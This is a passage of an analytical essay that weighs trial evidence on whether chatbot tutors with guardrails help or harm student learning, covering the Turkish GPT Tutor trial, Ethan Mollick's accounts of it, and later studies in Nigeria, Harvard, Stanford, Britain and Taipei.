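The missing solutions would have mattered a great deal with the GPT-4 of 2023, because a tutor that gets half the problems wrong will often give misleading hints. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but they still lack information about what a particular class tends to get wrong. Mollick and Mollick's blueprint in which a chatbot asks the teacher about sticking points comes closer to GPT Tutor because it collects that information.

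The trial offers no direct evidence on how well the Mollicks' prompt works. It also can't show which part of GPT Tutor prevented the harm, because Bastani and colleagues added the rules and the teachers' material together.

### Ethan Mollick's two accounts

Ethan Mollick has described the trial at some length at least twice, in the One Useful Thing posts *Post-apocalyptic education* (August 2024) and *Against "Brain Damage"* (July 2025). Both times he correctly reports the main result, that plain ChatGPT harmed learning and a version with a tutor prompt did not, but several of his details are wrong or misleading.

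In both posts he writes that students scored 17 per cent worse on their "final exam", which makes a loss measured within a single lesson sound like the result of a whole term. The students took a short test at the end of each session, straight after practising. The slip is understandable, because Bastani and colleagues use the same phrase once in an appendix.

He also calls the practice "homework", but students did it in class, with a teacher and another staff member there to keep them off other websites. The trial is therefore better evidence about supervised practice than about homework.

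Ethan Mollick's phrase "basic tutor prompt", from the 2024 post, fairly describes the prompt's rules. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, quotes Sungu as saying that the team used "fairly simple prompt engineering". But the phrase omits the solutions and common mistakes that teachers wrote for 57 problems, so a reader could easily conclude that any sensible prompt from the internet would have worked as well. In 2025 he wrote "better tutor prompt" instead, again without mentioning the teachers' material. He then recommended the Mollicks' own prompt, while conceding that nobody had developed a perfect one.

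The 2025 post also includes the claim that the harm happens "even when students have good intentions", because a chatbot will often give the answer to someone who only wanted guidance. This is plausible, and GPT Base would have done so. But the trial provides little evidence about well-meaning students, because far more of the students' opening messages asked for the answer than for help.

### Illusory knowledge

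Mollick uses the trial mainly to support his argument about illusory knowledge. Students who get answers and advice from an AI solve more problems and feel fluent, so they do not notice that they are learning less. He starts from an older Rutgers University study, in which homework improved test grades for 86 per cent of students in 2008 but only 45 per cent in 2017, when most were copying answers from the internet. The Rutgers researchers thought the students had made the commonsense mistake of assuming that a method that raised their homework scores would also raise their exam scores. Mollick also describes an illusion among teachers, who believe they can spot AI-written work and so see no urgent need to change their assignments. If he is right, neither group will notice the problem until an exam.

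The experiment in Turkey is a better test of the idea than the Rutgers figures, which cover a decade in which much else changed. Its results partly support the idea. In surveys after each test, students who had used GPT Base rated their learning and performance about as highly as control students did, although they had done worse. Mollick's claim that they "thought they learned a lot" goes further than this, since failing to notice a loss is a smaller error than believing in a large gain.

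The GPT Tutor group showed the clearer illusion. Those students thought they had done better on the test than control students thought they had, and they were wrong. The guardrails protected their learning but didn't help them judge it more accurately. They were also willing to give up nearly four more minutes of test time than the control group in exchange for AI help. The Hechinger Report covered their overconfidence, but Mollick doesn't mention it in either post. He should have, because he describes the Mollicks' own prompts as "designed to expose Illusory Knowledge".

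### Limits of the trial

The trial took place in a single, atypical school. More than three quarters of the students in the main analysis had two parents with degrees, and over 60 per cent had private tutoring. They studied only mathematics, where a chatbot's answer is easy to copy and easy for a grader to mark wrong. They had four sessions with a model from 2023, when chatbots were still a novelty, and took each test the same day, with no test of what they remembered a month later. The control classes also had no laptops, but laptop distraction is unlikely to have caused the harm, since the GPT Tutor classes had laptops too and did not fall behind.

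Later evidence on unguarded access is mixed. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs of reduced study time and weaker learning in data from a large mathematics platform. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that off-the-shelf AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores, with lasting gains for those who used it as a tutor. The harm in Turkey is best read as a result about teenagers who could get answers on demand and earned marks for them, conditions that also apply to much ordinary homework.

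The lack of any gain from GPT Tutor is harder to interpret. Mollick lists the trial among findings that well-prompted AI can help, because the tutor prompt removed the drop in scores. The Hechinger Report concluded that even a chatbot built to act like a tutor "doesn't necessarily help". The Hechinger Report's reading fits the evidence better, since avoiding harm is a low standard for something that needs laptops, software and teachers' time. But four sessions with an early, simple tutor cannot show that better ones won't work.

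### Consequences for the Mollicks' advice

The trial supports the Mollicks' concern about unguarded access. They warned in June 2023 that students might use AI as a "crutch", the same word Bastani and colleagues later used to describe what happened in the trial. The results also support the Mollicks' rule against giving answers, at least when combined with good teaching material, and their later emphasis on teachers adapting prompts to their own classes.

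The trial is less favourable to Mollick and Mollick's reliance on students to check the AI's output. Many students appear to have copied GPT Base's answers, although about half were wrong. They had not received the guidelines that Mollick and Mollick wrote for students, which might have helped a little, but they could gain marks by finishing.

The most serious difficulty is with the Mollicks' advice to experiment in class. They tell teachers to try to break a tutor by demanding the answer. GPT Base would quickly have failed that check, but GPT Tutor would probably have passed. A teacher would then have seen practice scores more than double, and the students would have thought they had done well on the test. It took an unassisted test and control classes to show that these students had learned no more than those who practised with a textbook.

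## Whether tutors with guardrails answer the criticism

Ethan Mollick's fullest reply to the evidence of harm is *Against "Brain Damage"*, his July 2025 post on One Useful Thing. He was responding to press coverage of an MIT Media Lab study in which students wrote essays alone, with Google or with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group remembered less of their own essays, and people began asking whether AI damages the brain. Mollick notes that the study was small and its follow-up four months later included only nine of the ChatGPT users. But he accepts that people who hand their thinking to an AI miss the chance to learn.

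He argues that the harm depends on how people use AI. With teacher guidance and a prompt based on sound teaching principles, he writes, AI "can greatly improve learning outcomes". He concedes that the evidence is early, no study is perfect, nobody has a perfect tutor prompt, and teachers will sometimes do better to avoid AI.

Researchers can test whether guardrails prevent harm by comparing students who use a guarded tutor with students who use a plain chatbot. They also need a group that spends the same time learning without AI, to see whether the guarded tutor improves on ordinary teaching. The Turkish trial made both comparisons. Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the harm but did no better than students who used a textbook.

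Mollick cites four other studies. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues evaluated an after-school programme in Nigeria for the World Bank. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, reports a trial in a Harvard physics course. Nie, Chandak and colleagues studied a very large Stanford programming course in *The GPT Surprise*. The fourth study is Malaysian. Mollick says in half a sentence, without numbers, that AI combined with teacher guidance and solid pedagogy led to more learning, so readers can't tell from his description which of the three mattered.

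| Study | Students with AI | Comparison | Main result | Guarded and unguarded AI compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | Supervised after-school sessions with tutoring prompts | No programme | Gain of 0.31 standard deviations overall, 0.23 in English | No |
| Kestin and colleagues | Purpose-built tutor, used at home | A class on the same material | More learning in less time | No |
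| Nie and colleagues | Offer of a general chat tool | No offer | Lower engagement, but higher exam scores among students who used it | No |

### Thirteen extra hours of English in Nigeria

The Nigerian programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, in nine state schools in Benin City. Students aged about 15 stayed after school twice a week for 90 minutes and worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a topic from the English curriculum, then walked round to keep them on task. The prompts told the model to act as a tutor rather than simply supply answers. De Simone and colleagues took some of the prompt structures from Mollick and Mollick's *Assigning AI*, so this is the closest of the four studies to a trial of the Mollicks' own method.

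The headline gain of 0.31 standard deviations comes from a test written for the programme, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Students who had spent six weeks with a chatbot were bound to have an advantage on those parts. The gain in English alone is a fairer measure, at 0.23 or 0.24 depending on rounding. The gain of 0.21 on the schools' regular English exam is fairer still, because the schools set that exam independently and it covered much more than the programme did.

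Mollick repeats the more striking claim that the programme achieved over twice as much as some of the best-performing education schemes. That comparison relies on converting the gains into 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling. The conversion makes a moderate gain sound enormous because it assumes that students there learn very little in a normal year. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of sessions would produce a gain of up to 2.2 standard deviations, close to the two that Bloom reported for one-to-one tutoring. The projection assumes that every session in a 36-week year would add as much as those in the trial, and a six-week trial can't establish that.

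The study also has smaller problems. Of the students who won a place, 64 per cent took the final test, compared with 50 per cent of the control group. After a standard correction for this uneven dropout, the English gain is still at least 0.20. The result also depends heavily on one girls' school. Without it, the overall gain falls to 0.16 and is only weakly significant. Students at every level benefited, but those who were already doing well, or came from better-off homes, benefited most.

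The largest problem, which Mollick acknowledges, is that the control group got nothing. Students in the programme got an average of 13 extra hours of English, with a teacher, a partner and a computer. De Simone and colleagues reply that tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, so the extra time is unlikely to explain the whole gain. That is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from other studies. Three of the researchers write in the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, "We cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone."

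If the alternative is no programme, a ministry has good reason to try this one. But the trial provides no direct evidence about guardrails, because no group used Copilot without the tutoring prompts.

### Harvard and Stanford

Extra teaching time cannot explain the Harvard result, because students spent less time with the AI tutor than in class. Over two weeks, each of the 194 undergraduates in the trial learned one topic in class and the other from the tutor. The class was a demanding comparison, since students solved problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. Miller called the course "very, very well taught" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

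This is the best evidence in Mollick's post that an AI tutor can beat good teaching. But the tutor relied on much more than a general prompt pasted into a chatbot. According to KQED, Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and students worked through the same activities. As with GPT Tutor, a teacher had supplied the subject knowledge. The tutor also encouraged students to think and make an attempt before it revealed the answer, a looser rule than the Mollicks' 2024 ban on giving answers.

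The Harvard researchers recommend the tutor for introducing students to difficult material, which would free class time for harder problems and group work. That is a narrower use than general homework help. Their trial had no group using plain ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the guardrails.

Mollick summarises the Stanford study as finding that "use of ChatGPT led to increased exam grades". The study's full title adds that offering the chat tool "Reduced Engagement but Increased Adopters' Exam Performances", where adopters are the students who took up the offer. A gain among adopters does not establish that offering ChatGPT to everyone would raise a course's average score, and the fall in engagement is a reason to doubt that it would. The study is also an odd one to cite in favour of good prompting, because Nie and colleagues studied generic chat tools. If anything,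 it suggests that some students can learn with a general chatbot.

### Newer trials

Two later trials are stronger than most of those in Mollick's post, but both gave every student who used AI a guarded version.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training in how to teach. When students got a question wrong, the platform gave some a written hint and connected others to a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor could edit or replace each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

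Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 per cent of the time after chats with LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after human tutoring alone and 56.2 per cent after a written hint. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over the human tutors is uncertain, as it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse than them to 12.4 points better. Its advantage over written hints is much more certain.

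The tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes, and a review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. This is encouraging, but the students were learning from an AI and a qualified teacher together. LearnLM also received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a school gave students the model without the tutors.

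*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes from the group behind the Turkish trial, with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani as senior authors. The researchers ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed the results of 770 students. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was prompted to avoid giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated each student's progress from their code and their conversations with the chatbot, then set the difficulty of the next problem.

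The students with the adaptive series scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without devices, a figure Ethan Mollick cited in May 2026. It measures the benefit of choosing better problems and does not measure whether the chatbot or its guardrails helped. The headline of Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (2026) makes this easy to miss.

The Taipei trial also exposes a weakness in relying on prompts. Chung and colleagues argue that a chatbot that waits for questions leaves too much to students, who often don't know what to ask. Both groups had the same guardrails and completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive series had better conversations with the chatbot, asking for explanations more and for answers less. How students used the tutor therefore still depended on whether the problems suited them. The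 researchers think the adaptive series helped by increasing engagement, including time spent on the problems, although their analysis can't prove it. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained nothing measurable.

A smaller American study found no clear gain from structured use of AI. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports that the economist Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same course and encouraged only one to use AI. That section was more engaged and more confident, but its exam scores were not significantly higher. Rojas cautions in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that with 57 students he could have missed a real benefit. The section's greater confidence also calls for some caution, because GPT Tutor's users judged their own learning badly.

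### Google's test of the Mollicks' prompt

Mollick says that "some education studies" have used the Mollicks' tutor prompt. Besides the Nigerian trial, which borrowed from it, the most informative is Google's first report on LearnLM, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024). Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 the prompt from *Assigning AI* and used the result as the baseline for LearnLM to beat. They called the prompt a "state-of-the-art externally validated tutor prompt".

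Their own system, LearnLM-Tutor, was a Gemini 1.0 model they had trained further on examples of good tutoring. Experts in each subject played students with both tutors, and experienced educators compared the conversations. The educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five criteria, including which tutor was more like an excellent human tutor and which helped the student more. They had no preference on accuracy.

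The margin was smaller than "four of five" suggests. When educators scored each conversation against a detailed list, LearnLM-Tutor was significantly better only at asking questions and giving the student openings to take part. In a separate test with 60 learners, it did significantly better on one of seven questions, about confidence in applying what they had learned. Google also judged its own product, and nobody measured whether students learned more from either tutor.

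Jurenka and colleagues tried prompting before they turned to extra training. It worked for simple instructions, such as matching vocabulary to a student's grade, but gave "unreliable and inconsistent results" for most of what good tutors do. A model's earlier training to be helpful can sometimes override a prompt. The Mollicks had reported similar lapses. The problem has probably lessened since then, because Jurenka and colleagues worked with Gemini 1.0, which dates from 2023, and noted that each new model was easier to control with a prompt.

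Stricter guardrails can also slow learners down and frustrate them. Early versions of LearnLM-Tutor did this by asking many unnecessary questions, and Google's team made later versions less insistent. The problem remained in 2025. In the British trial, 44 per cent of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating students. One tutor said a child who had the right answer and faced yet another question would typically react with "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

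### When the answer is one click away

A frustrated student at home can turn to any chatbot that will give the answer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have that option. In three experiments with 1,222 people, they gave some participants an AI assistant and then removed it without warning.

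The second experiment is more reliable than the first, in which the rules for excluding people may have left weaker participants in the AI group. Adults recruited online did fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. On three final problems without AI, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, but in this experiment that difference could be due to chance. The AI group did worse even though the AI's answers were correct, which supports the conclusion from the study in Turkey that a more accurate chatbot would not remove the harm.

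Mollick's argument that use matters gets some support from what participants said they had done with the AI:

| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, with no AI available | – | 77% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so differences between them may explain part of this pattern, even though the groups started with similar scores. Still, those who asked for hints did only about as well as the control group, much like the students with GPT Tutor, and most people asked for answers when nothing prevented them from doing so.

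The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and didn't affect anyone's grade, so they reveal little about years of schooling. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across populations, because records of AI use show what people do with it but not what they can do without it. Fan proposes linking those records to independent tests and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. That would test Mollick's claim far more directly than most of the studies he cites.

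In most of the trials, supervision or software restrictions, as well as the prompt, kept students using the guarded tutor. Staff in Turkey kept them off other websites, and teachers in Nigeria walked round the room. The Taipei platform blocked copying and pasting, and Chung and colleagues still had to exclude some students for suspected cheating. The Harvard students worked at home, but they were undergraduates at a highly selective university, and their tutor would eventually reveal the answer. These results are therefore weak evidence about how a 15-year-old would use the Mollicks' prompt when working alone to a deadline.

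Mollick's answer to this in 2025 was largely self-discipline. He wrote that the fear of AI damaging our brains is "actually a fear of our own laziness", and advised people to think and write first and use AI afterwards. This is good advice for a professor who wants to write well, but much less useful to a student who just wants to finish. By May 2026, Mollick was conceding that better tools could solve only part of the problem.

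Schools can change how much students gain from copying a chatbot's answers. In Turkey, practice counted towards the grade, so copying could improve it. In Taipei, students had to complete their homework and pass a supervised written exam to earn a certificate they could use in college applications. Students who had copied all their homework would still have had to take that exam without a chatbot. Mollick has also defended handwritten exams, and for homework they may be a more dependable guardrail than anything in a prompt.
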